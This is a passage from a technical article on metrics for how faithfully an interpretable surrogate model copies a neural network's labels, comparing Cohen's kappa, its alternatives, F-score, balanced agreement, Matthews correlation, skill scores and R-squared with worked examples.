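Kappa can still be high when a surrogate ignores several rare labels. The previous section described a surrogate that covers only three of ten diagnoses. Its network gives those three to 40%, 30% and 20% of patients, and the surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of patients. If the surrogate gives the most common diagnosis to the remaining 10%, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 33%, so kappa is 0.85.

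### How precise kappa is

Kappa is less stable than the agreement rate when one label dominates, because it depends heavily on the few cases with the rare label. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend a bootstrap interval. For the 1,000 screening patients, this means drawing 1,000 patients at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping each patient's two labels together, and then calculating kappa for the new sample. After several thousand repetitions, one reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the kappa values.

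For tables as large as B's and C's, the standard large-sample formula should come close to the bootstrap. It gives an interval for kappa of about 0.46 to 0.70 for B and 0.90 to 0.94 for C. Both surrogates have an agreement rate of 96%, plus or minus 1.2 points, but B's interval for kappa is five times as wide because its kappa depends mostly on the only 70 patients who get a positive label from B or its network. Measuring B's kappa as precisely as C's would take about 24,000 patients. For a single test split of the 20news data, with about 3,800 posts, the margin around the kappa of 0.31 is plus or minus about 0.08.

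Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 cases as a rule of thumb. They meant this for experiments with people, where each case takes time and the designers can keep the two outcomes reasonably balanced. Testing a surrogate for a screening network requires more cases, which can come from undiagnosed records.

The bootstrap can fail in small samples. If the network labels 3 of 60 patients positive, about one resample in twenty contains none of them. Kappa is then 0 if the surrogate labels anyone in the resample positive, however good the surrogate is, and this pulls the interval down. If the surrogate labels nobody positive either, the models agree on every patient and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. This is reasonable, because we can't tell from a sample without any of the network's positives whether the surrogate copies them.

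The researcher should repeat the entire calculation behind the reported figure on every resample, as Klein and colleagues did when they reanalysed a benchmark whose scores were averages of averages. For a kappa averaged over cross-validation folds, this means resampling within each fold and averaging again. To compare two surrogates of the same network, one calculates both kappas on each resample and looks at the interval for their difference.

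### Kappa as a probability of copying

Klein and colleagues also give kappa a concrete meaning. Imagine a surrogate that copies the network's label with probability $p$ and otherwise draws a label at random, using the same label frequencies as the network. It matches the network whenever it copies, and in the remaining cases it matches with the chance agreement $p_e$. Therefore

$$p_o = p + (1-p)\,p_e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \kappa$$

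When both models have the same label frequencies, kappa equals the probability that the surrogate copies the network's label rather than assigning one at random. B's table is what we would expect from a surrogate that copies the network on 57.9% of patients and labels a random 5% of the others positive. It would copy about 29 of the network's 50 positives and match about one more by chance, for a total of 30.

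This describes B's score, not how B works. B is a fixed tree that never draws labels at random, and its failures may all lie in one group, such as patients under 40. "Copying" also refers only to the labels, which a tree can reproduce by splitting on different features from those the network uses.

If the frequencies differ, a second term enters. With $P$ for the network's label shares and $Q$ for the surrogate's, Klein and colleagues prove that

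$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \times \frac{1-\sum_k P_k^2}{1-\sum_k P_k Q_k}$$

The fraction, which they call the mismatch factor, equals 1 when the frequencies match. It also equals 1 when the network gives all labels equally often, whatever labels the surrogate gives. With two labels, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the share of the network's positives that the surrogate also labels positive, minus the share of the network's negatives that it labels positive. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J.

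| Surrogate | Network's positives | Surrogate's positives | Copying probability | Mismatch factor | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Deeper tree | 5.0% | 8.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Alarm-prone tree | 5.0% | 19.8% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 20news tree | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.20 | 1.54 | 0.31 |

The factor lowers kappa for a surrogate that uses the rare label too often and raises it for one that uses it too seldom. The 20news tree has a kappa of 0.31 but copies its model with a probability of only about 0.20, so reading kappa as a copying probability would overrate the tree by about half. The alarm-prone tree has the highest copying probability of the four because it finds almost all the positives, and its false alarms show up only in the factor. A researcher who reports kappa for a surrogate should therefore also report both models' label frequencies.

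### The ceiling set by unequal frequencies

A surrogate that labels 198 patients positive can't match a network that labels only 50 positive, however well it chooses them. Two models can agree on label $k$ at most as often as the one that uses it less, so

$$p_o \le \sum_k \min(\hat{p}_k, \hat{q}_k), \qquad \kappa_{\max} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\hat{p}_k, \hat{q}_k) - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For the alarm-prone tree, agreement can reach at most 0.050 + 0.802 = 85.2%, so its maximum kappa is 0.35. The maximum is 0.72 for the deeper tree and 0.41 for the 20news tree. B predicts each class as often as its network does, so its maximum is 1.

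Some statisticians rescale kappa to allow for these limits. Klein and colleagues cite one such proposal, made by Veli Safak in 2020. Rescaling is useful when, for example, two doctors have different thresholds for diagnosing an illness and neither is the authority. A researcher may then want to know whether they rank patients alike despite that difference.

A surrogate should not get this allowance. The network is the reference, so how often it gives each label is part of what the surrogate has to reproduce. Dividing kappa by its ceiling also favors the wrong surrogates. The alarm-prone tree would score 0.95 and B only 0.58. A tree that found only one of the network's 50 positives and raised no false alarms would score a perfect 1, although its kappa is 0.04.

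In Young's data on sycophancy hints, the pipeline labeled 97% of cases "yes" and Sonnet labeled 54% "yes". They agreed on 56.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.06. The highest kappa possible with those frequencies is 0.064, so the rescaled kappa would be 0.93, even though the two classifiers disagreed on 885 of 2,034 cases.

The ceiling is still useful for diagnosing a surrogate's errors. The 20news tree's kappa is 0.69 short of perfect. Of this, 0.59 comes from using the atheism label too rarely, and only 0.10 from putting it on the wrong posts. Its builder should try to get the tree to label more posts as atheism, for example by relabeling some leaves, and then measure kappa again.

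### The objection that kappa falls when one label dominates

Feinstein and Cicchetti objected in 1990 that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate the objection with tables of 100 cases, including these three:

| Both "yes" | First rater only | Second rater only | Both "no" | Agreement | Kappa |
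|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

The low values do look unfair if the raters are two doctors who know the illness well, since nearly all the patients have it and the doctors correctly say so. But low values are appropriate for a network and its surrogate. In the middle row, the network predicts "no" ten times and the surrogate reproduces five of those predictions. In the bottom row, it reproduces none of them, so a kappa near zero is appropriate despite 90% agreement.

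Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can be higher when the raters' frequencies differ more. In two further tables, the agreement is 60% and the network predicts "yes" for 60 of 100 cases. A surrogate that predicts "yes" for 70 cases has a kappa of 0.13, while one that predicts it for only 30 has a kappa of 0.26. The higher kappa makes sense because the second surrogate separates the cases better. The network also predicts "yes" for 25 of its 30 "yes" cases, or 83%, but for only 45 of the first surrogate's 70, or 64%, which is hardly better than the 60% expected from picking cases at random.

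One part of the objection survives. Kappa depends on the population as well as on the surrogate. Suppose B always finds 60% of its network's positives and 97.9% of its negatives, and only the share of positives changes:

| Network's positives | B's agreement | B's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 90.3% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 78.9% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 63.8% | 0.22 |

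The same effect accounts for about two thirds of C's lead over B in kappa, because C's population is balanced. The other third comes from better copying. If C's network labelled only 5% of patients positive and C still matched 96% of the network's labels in each class, its agreement would stay at 96% but its kappa would fall from 0.92 to 0.69.

Statisticians disagree about whether this dependence is a fault. *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) argues that it is inevitable and that kappa correctly describes a classifier's performance. The fall in C's kappa to 0.69 supports this view, because 38 of the 86 patients C would label positive in the new population (44%) would be false alarms. C's rules would therefore mislead readers much more often there about what makes the network label a patient positive.

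*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) takes the opposite view and lists kappa among the measures that are not robust to class imbalance. The problem appears when someone uses kappa to choose a classifier. At a base rate of 5%, B has a slightly higher kappa than the deeper tree, 0.58 to 0.57. If half the patients were positive and each tree copied each label as accurately as before, the deeper tree would have the higher kappa, 0.75 to 0.58. False alarms count for more when positives are rare, so kappa then favours surrogates that raise fewer of them, even if they miss more positives.

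The paper's remedy is a weighted average of kappa and Youden's J:

$$\kappa_{\text{rb}} = \frac{d}{d+D}\,J + \frac{D}{d+D}\,\kappa$$

Here $D$ is the chance disagreement, $1-p_e$, and $d$ is a number the user chooses. As positives become rarer, $D$ shrinks and J counts for more. With $d = 0.1$, the deeper tree scores 0.65, B 0.58 and the alarm-prone tree 0.48. This order makes sense for an engineer who cares more about missed positives than about false alarms. But a different $d$ can change the order, so the choice needs a reason, as it does when setting misclassification costs.

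Kappa's dependence on the population matters little for a surrogate with a fixed purpose. The engineer wants to know how well the tree copies the network on the patients the network will see, so kappa on those patients is the relevant figure. Comparing kappas from data sets with different base rates is misleading, and the table of Ramon and colleagues' trees above should be read with that in mind. The 20news tree's kappa is low partly because atheism posts are rare, but the tree also misses nearly four fifths of those posts, and changing the population would not fix that.

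### Scott's pi, prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1

Three of the best-known replacements proposed for kappa keep its formula, $(p_o - p_e)/(1-p_e)$, and change only how they calculate the chance agreement $p_e$.

- Scott's pi, from 1955, is older than kappa. It replaces the two models' separate frequencies with their average. If $m$ is the average share of positives, then $p_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$.
- Prevalence-adjusted kappa (in full, "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK) sets $p_e$ to ½ for two labels, whatever the frequencies. The result simplifies to $2p_o - 1$.
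- Gwet's AC1 uses $p_e = 2m(1-m)$.

On balanced data the choice hardly matters. AgreeStat's chapter works through a table with 75% agreement in which one rater puts 55% of cases in the first category and the other 40%. Kappa is 0.51 and the other three are all 0.50. With a dominant label they give very different verdicts:

| Surrogate | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
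|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (constant) | 95.0% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 96.0% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Deeper tree | 94.5% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 20news tree | 96.4% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| C | 96.0% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Scott's pi is nearly the same as kappa. For two labels, its chance agreement is higher by half the squared difference between the two models' shares of positives, so pi is slightly lower than kappa when the surrogate's label frequencies differ from the network's. A's pi is just below zero. Either measure would do for a surrogate, but more readers know kappa.

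Prevalence-adjusted kappa is the agreement rate on a different scale, so it always ranks surrogates in the same order as the agreement rate. It gives the constant surrogate 0.90. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how consistently people rate streets from online images, reports it next to kappa and warns that the two don't measure the same agreement.

Gwet's AC1 goes further in the same direction. Its chance agreement equals Scott's chance *dis*agreement, since $2m(1-m) = 1 - [m^2 + (1-m)^2]$. When one label dominates, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa therefore subtract the most for chance, and AC1 subtracts the least. For A, the chance term is 0.951 under Scott's pi and 0.049 under AC1, so AC1 gives A, which has learned nothing, a higher score (0.95) than C (0.92), which copies 96% of each label.

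Prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1 suit the problem that Gwet and others wanted to solve. Two experienced doctors who both call nearly every patient healthy are mostly not guessing, and Gwet doubts that such agreement should count as chance. We can often assume that doctors examined the patient, but we can't assume that a surrogate uses its inputs, because a tree with no splits can also label every case negative. When one label dominates, a surrogate's agreement rate therefore needs correcting for chance, and both measures undo that correction.

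Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B-statistic, partly because it stays closer to the observed agreement when one label dominates. That is a disadvantage for surrogates, because the constant surrogate's B equals its agreement rate. The statistic is the sum of the squared diagonal cells divided by the sum of the products of matching row and column totals, which here is 950²/(950 × 1,000) = 0.95.

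### Why the usual verbal labels don't transfer

Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Young uses this scale to describe the agreement on "grader" hints as moderate and on "unethical" hints as fair. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but they thought the scale useful as a guide.

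For surrogates, these verbal grades are worse than arbitrary because they change with the population. B copies each of its network's labels at the same rate in every population, yet its agreement is "fair" if the network labels 1% of patients positive, "moderate" at 5%, "substantial" at 20%, "moderate" again at 50% and "fair" at 90%.

The words also seem too generous for a surrogate model. Suppose the network and the surrogate each label 5% of patients positive. A kappa of 0.61, just enough for "substantial", then means that the surrogate misses 37% of the network's positives. Two doctors who agreed this closely might well count as consistent, given how hard diagnosis is, but an engineer who uses the surrogate to predict the network's alarms would miss more than a third of them.

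The scale is even less suitable for the alternatives to kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels don't apply to AC1. Under those labels, the constant surrogate's AC1 would count as "almost perfect" agreement with the network.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, advises reporting kappa with a confidence interval and the raw agreement, adding other measures when the labels are unbalanced, and interpreting kappa only in context. For a surrogate, the context can supply a target value. If the surrogate and the network both label a share $\pi$ of cases positive, the surrogate finds a share $\kappa + (1-\kappa)\pi$ of the network's positives. With $\pi = 0.05$, a tree therefore needs a kappa of at least 0.89 to find 90% of the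 screening network's positives.

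## Measuring agreement by class and against a named baseline

Kappa and the raw agreement rate would both stay the same if a network and its surrogate exchanged labels. But their roles differ, since the surrogate is meant to copy the network. The deeper tree from the screening example finds 40 of its network's 50 positives and raises 45 false alarms. With the labels exchanged, the surrogate would find 40 of 85 positives and raise 10 false alarms. Kappa is 0.57 in both cases, but the errors would mislead an engineer differently. The real tree's rules describe many alarms that the network never raises, whereas the exchanged surrogate's rules would leave more than half of the network's alarms unexplained.

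### Recall, precision and F-score with the network's labels as truth

The usual measures of a classifier's accuracy for one class also work for surrogates, provided the network's labels take the place of the true ones. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ again for the cells of the agreement table (both positive, network only, surrogate only),

$$\text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad F = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

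Recall is the share of the network's positives that the surrogate also labels positive. Precision is the share of the surrogate's positives that the network also labels positive. The F-score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Surrogate B matches 30 of its network's 50 positives and labels 20 of the network's negatives as positive, so all three measures are 0.60.

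An engineer who wants to know when the network raises an alarm needs a surrogate with high recall. Precision matters more to someone who relies on a single rule, since a rule predicts the network's output only for the cases it covers. *Unifying VXAI* cites researchers who measure an individual rule's fidelity by its precision.

Recall and precision can each be misleading on their own. A surrogate that labels all 1,000 patients positive has a recall of 1 but an F-score of only 0.10, and one that labels a single patient positive, correctly, has a precision of 1 but an F-score of only 0.04.

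Ramon and colleagues report all three measures for the rules they extracted from random forests that predict personality traits:

| Trait | Agreement | Recall | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 79.0% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 75.8% | 45.8% | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| Extraversion | 78.5% | 45.4% | 81.9% | 58.4% |
| Agreeableness | 81.6% | 59.8% | 67.3% | 63.4% |
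| Openness | 72.1% | 45.7% | 57.3% | 50.8% |

The rules for neuroticism and extraversion have nearly the same agreement rate but make different errors. The extraversion rules miss more than half of the people whom the forest labels "high", but when they give that label, it usually matches the forest's. Recall and precision together also show how often the rules give the label, which is for 18.5% of people, compared with 33.3% for the forest. Because of this difference, their kappa is 0.45, lower than the 0.52 that the same agreement rate would give if the rules used the label as often as the forest.

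Ramon and colleagues write that the rules "achieve high levels of reliability", citing their precision. That description is fair for extraversion, but for openness the forest does not predict "high" for 43% of the cases that the rules label "high".

### What the F-score leaves out

Surrogates that make very different errors can have nearly the same F-score. A tree that finds all 50 of the screening network's positives and raises 67 false alarms scores 0.60, like B, while one that finds only 21 of them and raises no false alarms scores 0.59. The F-score weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, so a reader who cares more about one of them needs recall and precision separately.

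The F-score also leaves out the cases that both models label negative, so it depends on which class one calls positive. If "negative" were the positive class, B's score would be $2 \times 930 / (2 \times 930 + 40) = 0.98$ instead of 0.60. The constant surrogate A would go from 0 to 0.97. In general, a surrogate that gives every case the positive label scores

$$F = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that the network labels positive. This is 0.10 when the share is 5% and 0.95 when it is 90%. The F-score therefore exposes a constant surrogate only if the positive class is the rarer one. Averaging the F-scores of both classes, known as macro-F, removes the choice. It gives B 0.79 and A 0.49.

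In 2017, Bastani and colleagues used the F-score for every two-label task, including the breast-cancer data, where their tree scored 0.956 against the neural network's labels. About 63% of the 569 tumours are benign. If the network labels the same share benign, a surrogate that always predicts "benign" would score 0.77 with "benign" as the positive class and 0 with "malignant". The tree's score is good in either case, but its lead over this trivial surrogate is far larger if "malignant" is the positive class.

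On prostate-cancer data from 97 patients, the surrogate tree had an F-score of 0.842 against the network's labels, while the network scored only 0.723 against the true labels. A surrogate's F-score, like its agreement rate, can be high even if the network predicts poorly.

### Agreement for each label

With more than two labels, one can calculate recall for each label separately. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, define an explanation's fidelity for one class in this way. They take the cases the model gives that label and calculate the share that the explanation labels the same way. Their explanations consist of itemsets, combinations of feature values strongly associated with one label. To label a new case, the method adds up the strengths of the matching itemsets for each label and picks the label with the highest total.

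They tested the method on neural networks for six data sets, and on two other kinds of model for three of those. Its class-wise fidelity ranged from 0.829 on data about thyroid patients to 0.887 on a collection of questions sorted into 50 types. It scored higher than every competing method on all the data sets except the thyroid one, where LIME, which fits a linear model around each case, scored higher.

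The published table gives one score per data set, which loses most of the benefit of measuring each class separately. If 0.887 is a plain average over the 50 question types, five types could have a recall of zero while the other 45 average 0.986. The score might also be a weighted average, and then it could carry no new information at all, because

$$\text{agreement rate} = \sum_k \hat{p}_k \times \text{recall}_k$$

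where $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of cases to which the network gives label $k$. Weighting each label's recall by its frequency simply gives back the agreement rate.

Recall for one label also ignores false alarms. A surrogate that labels every text message as spam has perfect recall for spam and zero recall for ordinary messages. Listing the recall of every label helps, since a false alarm for one label is a miss for another, but the drop in recall may be hard to notice. B's 20 false alarms make up 40% of its positive labels, yet they lower its recall for negatives only from 100% to 97.9%.

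### Balanced agreement

Balanced agreement is the plain average of the recalls, so every label counts equally however rare it is:

$$\text{balanced agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{recall}_k$$

For B, balanced agreement is (0.60 + 0.979)/2 = 0.79. A constant surrogate scores $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels the network uses.

Balanced agreement, the mean of the recalls for each class, is most useful when there are many labels. For example, a surrogate that copies only the three most common of ten diagnoses can have an agreement rate of 90% and a kappa of 0.85. Its recall is 1 for those three diagnoses and 0 for the other seven, so its balanced agreement is 0.30.

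Balanced agreement also stays the same when the mix of labels changes, provided the surrogate copies each label as well as before. B scores 0.79 whether its network labels 1% of patients positive or 90%. This makes it better than kappa for comparing how well surrogates copy networks with different base rates.

However, balanced agreement gives false alarms very little weight when positives are rare. The alarm-prone tree has a balanced agreement of 0.90, the highest of any surrogate for the screening network, although three quarters of its positive labels are false alarms. With two labels, balanced agreement is $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's J from the previous section, so this tree also has the highest $J$.

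An average can also conceal a failure on one class. Tredowicz and colleagues report a balanced agreement of 67% for beagles against similar classes, using the flexible surrogate that they train first and then simplify into a scorecard. That surrogate rejected only 34% of the similar images that the network rejects, so it must have accepted practically all of the network's beagles to average 67%. The scorecard rejected only 16% of the similar images.

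The rare label also makes balanced agreement imprecise. The main beagle test had 64 positives, so one positive changed balanced agreement by 0.78 percentage points, about as much as sixty negatives. B's margin of error is about 7 points on balanced agreement, compared with 1.2 points on the agreement rate, because half of the balanced score depends on 50 patients.

### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' labels, with positive coded as 1 and negative as 0. With $d$ for the cases that both models label negative, it is

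$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

For B this gives (30 × 930 − 20 × 20)/47,500 = 0.58, the same as kappa. The two measures are equal when one model predicts each label as often as the other does. Otherwise the Matthews correlation is further from zero than kappa.

| Surrogate | Recall | Precision | F-score | Balanced agreement | Matthews correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
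| A (constant) | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Deeper tree | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Alarm-prone tree | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| C (different network) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The square of the Matthews correlation is the product of two differences. The first is Youden's J, which is calculated from the tree's labels within each of the network's classes and is 0.75 for the deeper tree. The second is calculated from the network's labels within each of the tree's classes. The network gives a positive label to 47.1% of the cases the tree labels positive and 1.1% of those the tree labels negative, a difference of 0.46. The correlation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.46, or 0.59. A surrogate needs both differences to be reasonably large to score well, which is why the alarm-prone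 tree scores much lower here than on balanced agreement.

Swapping the names "positive" and "negative" can change the F-score but not the Matthews correlation. Swapping the network and the surrogate doesn't change the Matthews correlation either, so it does not address the asymmetry between them. It also penalizes a surrogate less than kappa does for using a label too often or too seldom. A tree that finds one of the 50 positives and raises no false alarms has a Matthews correlation of 0.14 and a kappa of 0.04. Kappa is the better measure here because a surrogate should reproduce the network's label frequencies.

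### Skill against a named baseline

None of these measures directly answers a practical question: how much better does the surrogate predict the network's labels than some simple alternative? Weather forecasters face the same question when they compare a forecast with the seasonal average, and they answer it with a skill score. For a surrogate $g$ and a baseline $r$,

$$\text{skill}(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D(g)}{D(r)}$$

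where $D$ is the share of cases on which a model disagrees with the network. The score is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate no better than the baseline, and negative for a worse one.

B disagrees with the network on 40 patients and the constant surrogate on 50, so B's skill is 1 − 40/50 = 0.20, meaning it removes a fifth of the constant surrogate's disagreement. B's kappa of 0.58 is calculated the same way, as 1 − 40/95, but the baseline is B's own labels shuffled among the patients. Shuffling produces 95 disagreements on average, 47.5 misses and 47.5 false alarms. The constant surrogate produces only 50, all of them misses, so it is much harder to beat.

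With two labels, when positives are the rarer one, skill against the constant surrogate simplifies to

$$\text{skill} = \frac{a-c}{a+b}$$

This is the number of positives the surrogate finds minus its false alarms, divided by the network's positives. It is above zero only if more than half of the surrogate's positive labels are correct. The deeper tree has a precision of 0.47, so its skill is −0.10. The alarm-prone tree's skill is −2.04. Kappa is above zero here if precision exceeds 0.05, which is the precision of the surrogate's labels when shuffled.

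If both models label the same share $\pi$ of cases positive, the two scores have a fixed relation:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - 2(1-\pi)(1-\kappa)$$

When $\pi$ is 5%, a surrogate needs a kappa above 0.47 to beat the constant surrogate. When $\pi$ is 50%, the two scores are identical, and C gets 0.92 on both.

Surrogates of the same network share one baseline, so skill ranks them in the same order as the agreement rate does. Choosing a tree by skill therefore favours near-constant trees just as much as choosing by agreement. Skill is also imprecise when the baseline makes few errors. B's score has a margin of error of about ±0.25, which is larger than the score itself.

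The size of the score depends heavily on the baseline. For the personality rules, one can calculate skill against both the random explanation and the constant surrogate:

| Trait | Skill against random explanation | Skill against constant surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.12 |

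The openness rules remove about a third of the disagreement in one comparison and an eighth in the other. A report of "35% skill" means almost nothing unless it names the baseline.

The baseline can also be a competing extraction method. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a program that controls a car in a simulated valley (the mountain car task). Their tree chose the same action as the program 81.3% of the time, and a CART tree did so 78.6% of the time. With CART as the baseline, the skill is 1 − 18.7/21.4 = 0.13, so their method removed only about an eighth of CART's disagreement with the program. This comparison is more useful for choosing between extraction methods than one with a constant surrogate, which both trees may beat easily.

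### R-squared as a skill score

When a network predicts a number, researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity by $R^2$, as Eshbaugh did. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, define it for a linear surrogate of a regression model as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of the model's outputs. The denominator is the squared error of a predictor that always gives that average. $R^2$ is therefore already a skill score, with squared error in place of disagreement and a constant as the baseline.

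One can even calculate it for labels by coding them as 1 and 0. The squared error of each disagreement is then 1. For the screening network, the average is 0.05, and always predicting 0.05 gives a total squared error of 47.5. This makes it possible to compare three baselines for B's 40 disagreements:

| Baseline | Baseline's error per 1,000 patients | Score | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own labels, shuffled | 95 | Kappa | 0.58 |
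| Always "negative" | 50 | Skill | 0.20 |
| Always 0.05 | 47.5 | $R^2$ | 0.16 |

$R^2$ is common for both global and local surrogates. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe an earlier study that used it to compare four kinds of surrogate tree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses it to measure fidelity on artificial cases generated around the case being explained.

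A surrogate with a high $R^2$ can still make errors that matter. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical prediction models and built a readable surrogate of each. Its surrogates had a higher $R^2$ than a human analyst's for 28 of the 32 models, but they were longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. They were least faithful for neural networks, where the lowest average $R^2$ for a model was still 0.923. Yet these surrogates differed from the networks by an average of 0.269 on the log-odds scale. A difference of that size turns a predicted risk of 10% into 12.7% or 7.8%, which can change the decision if a hospital refers patients above 12%.

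$R^2$ also depends on how much the network's outputs vary. If a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.923 were tested on a group of similar patients whose outputs had half the standard deviation, its $R^2$ would fall to 0.69 even with the same average squared error, because the constant baseline does better when the outputs are close together. The raw error is therefore worth reporting too, as in the clinical audit.

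$R^2$ also differs from the squared correlation, although the two are equal for an ordinary linear regression on its own training data. A surrogate whose outputs are always twice the network's correlates perfectly with it but may have a very poor $R^2$. *Unifying VXAI* lists correlation as a fidelity measure, but correlation suits only a reader who wants to know whether the outputs rise and fall together.

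### Target-Model Skill for predicted probabilities

Most classification networks output a probability, and a surrogate tree can do so too, by reporting the share of positives in each leaf. Burger scores such surrogates with Target-Model Skill, which uses the skill formula with the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$\text{TMS}(g; r) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(g(X)-f(X))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(r(X)-f(X))^2]}$$

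The expectation is over whatever population of inputs the evaluator chooses, and $r$ is any reference predictor that the evaluator names.

The squared difference is the extra squared error the surrogate would be expected to make, compared with the network, if the network's probabilities were true. Burger calls this the surrogate's regret. Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.9 probability of illness and the surrogate gives 0.6. If the true probability were 0.9, the surrogate's expected squared error would be 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18, and the network's would be 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The difference between these errors is 0.09, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)².

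Scoring the tree's probabilities also gives credit for splits that don't change its labels. The earlier question that isolates a group with 40% positives is one such split, because both leaves still get the label "negative". If this is the tree's only question, with 50 patients in the group and leaf outputs of 0.40 and 0.03, the tree's squared error against the network's labels is 14% lower than that of always predicting 0.05.

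Burger tested the measure on local surrogates. The target was a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 locations where the network's output was close to 0.5, drew 3,000 random points around each, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels there. He compared the two models' probabilities on 4,500 new points per location. The baseline always predicted the network's average probability over the points used for fitting.

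| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Average squared difference | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogates score well over whole neighbourhoods but poorly near the points they are meant to explain. The overall score hardly reflects this, because fewer than one test point in twenty lies that close. At the explained points, where the network's output is about 0.5, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average.

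The drop in skill has two causes. The surrogates' squared error near the explained points is about twice the overall figure, and the published averages imply that the baseline's error is lower there, at roughly 0.15 compared with 0.21 overall. Since either cause or both can lower a skill score, readers need the raw errors to tell which applies, so Burger reports them beside the skill scores.

The score also depends on whether surrogates are compared with the network's labels or its probabilities. Near the explained points, the same surrogates had an average squared error of 0.203 against labels and 0.109 against probabilities. Close to the threshold, scoring against labels heavily penalizes even a surrogate that outputs exactly the network's probability.

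These numbers come from one artificial task with two inputs, and Burger chose locations on the network's decision boundary, where a simple surrogate is likely to struggle. They can't be used to estimate how large the gap would be for a typical surrogate. But averaging can hide poor copying in a global tree too.

### Matching the measure to the question

The values for B in this table all come from the same 1,000 patients.

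| Question | Measure | Value for B | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the surrogate give the network's label? | Agreement rate | 0.96 | The constant surrogate's agreement rate |
| How many of the network's positives does it find? | Recall | 0.60 | Precision |
| How often does the network confirm its positives? | Precision | 0.60 | Recall |
| How well does it copy one rare label, counting misses and false alarms equally? | F-score | 0.60 | Which label is positive |
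| Does it copy rare labels as well as common ones? | Balanced agreement | 0.79 | Each label's recall and number of cases |
| How strongly do the two models' labels correlate? | Matthews correlation | 0.58 | Both models' label frequencies |
| Does it match the network more often than its own shuffled labels would? | Kappa | 0.58 | Both models' label frequencies |
| Is it better than a particular simple predictor? | Skill score | 0.20 against the constant surrogate | The baseline's name and disagreement rate |
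| How closely does it reproduce the network's numbers or probabilities? | $R^2$ or Target-Model Skill | 0.16 ($R^2$, labels coded 1 and 0) | The raw error and the population of inputs |

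## Separating copied behaviour from shared accuracy

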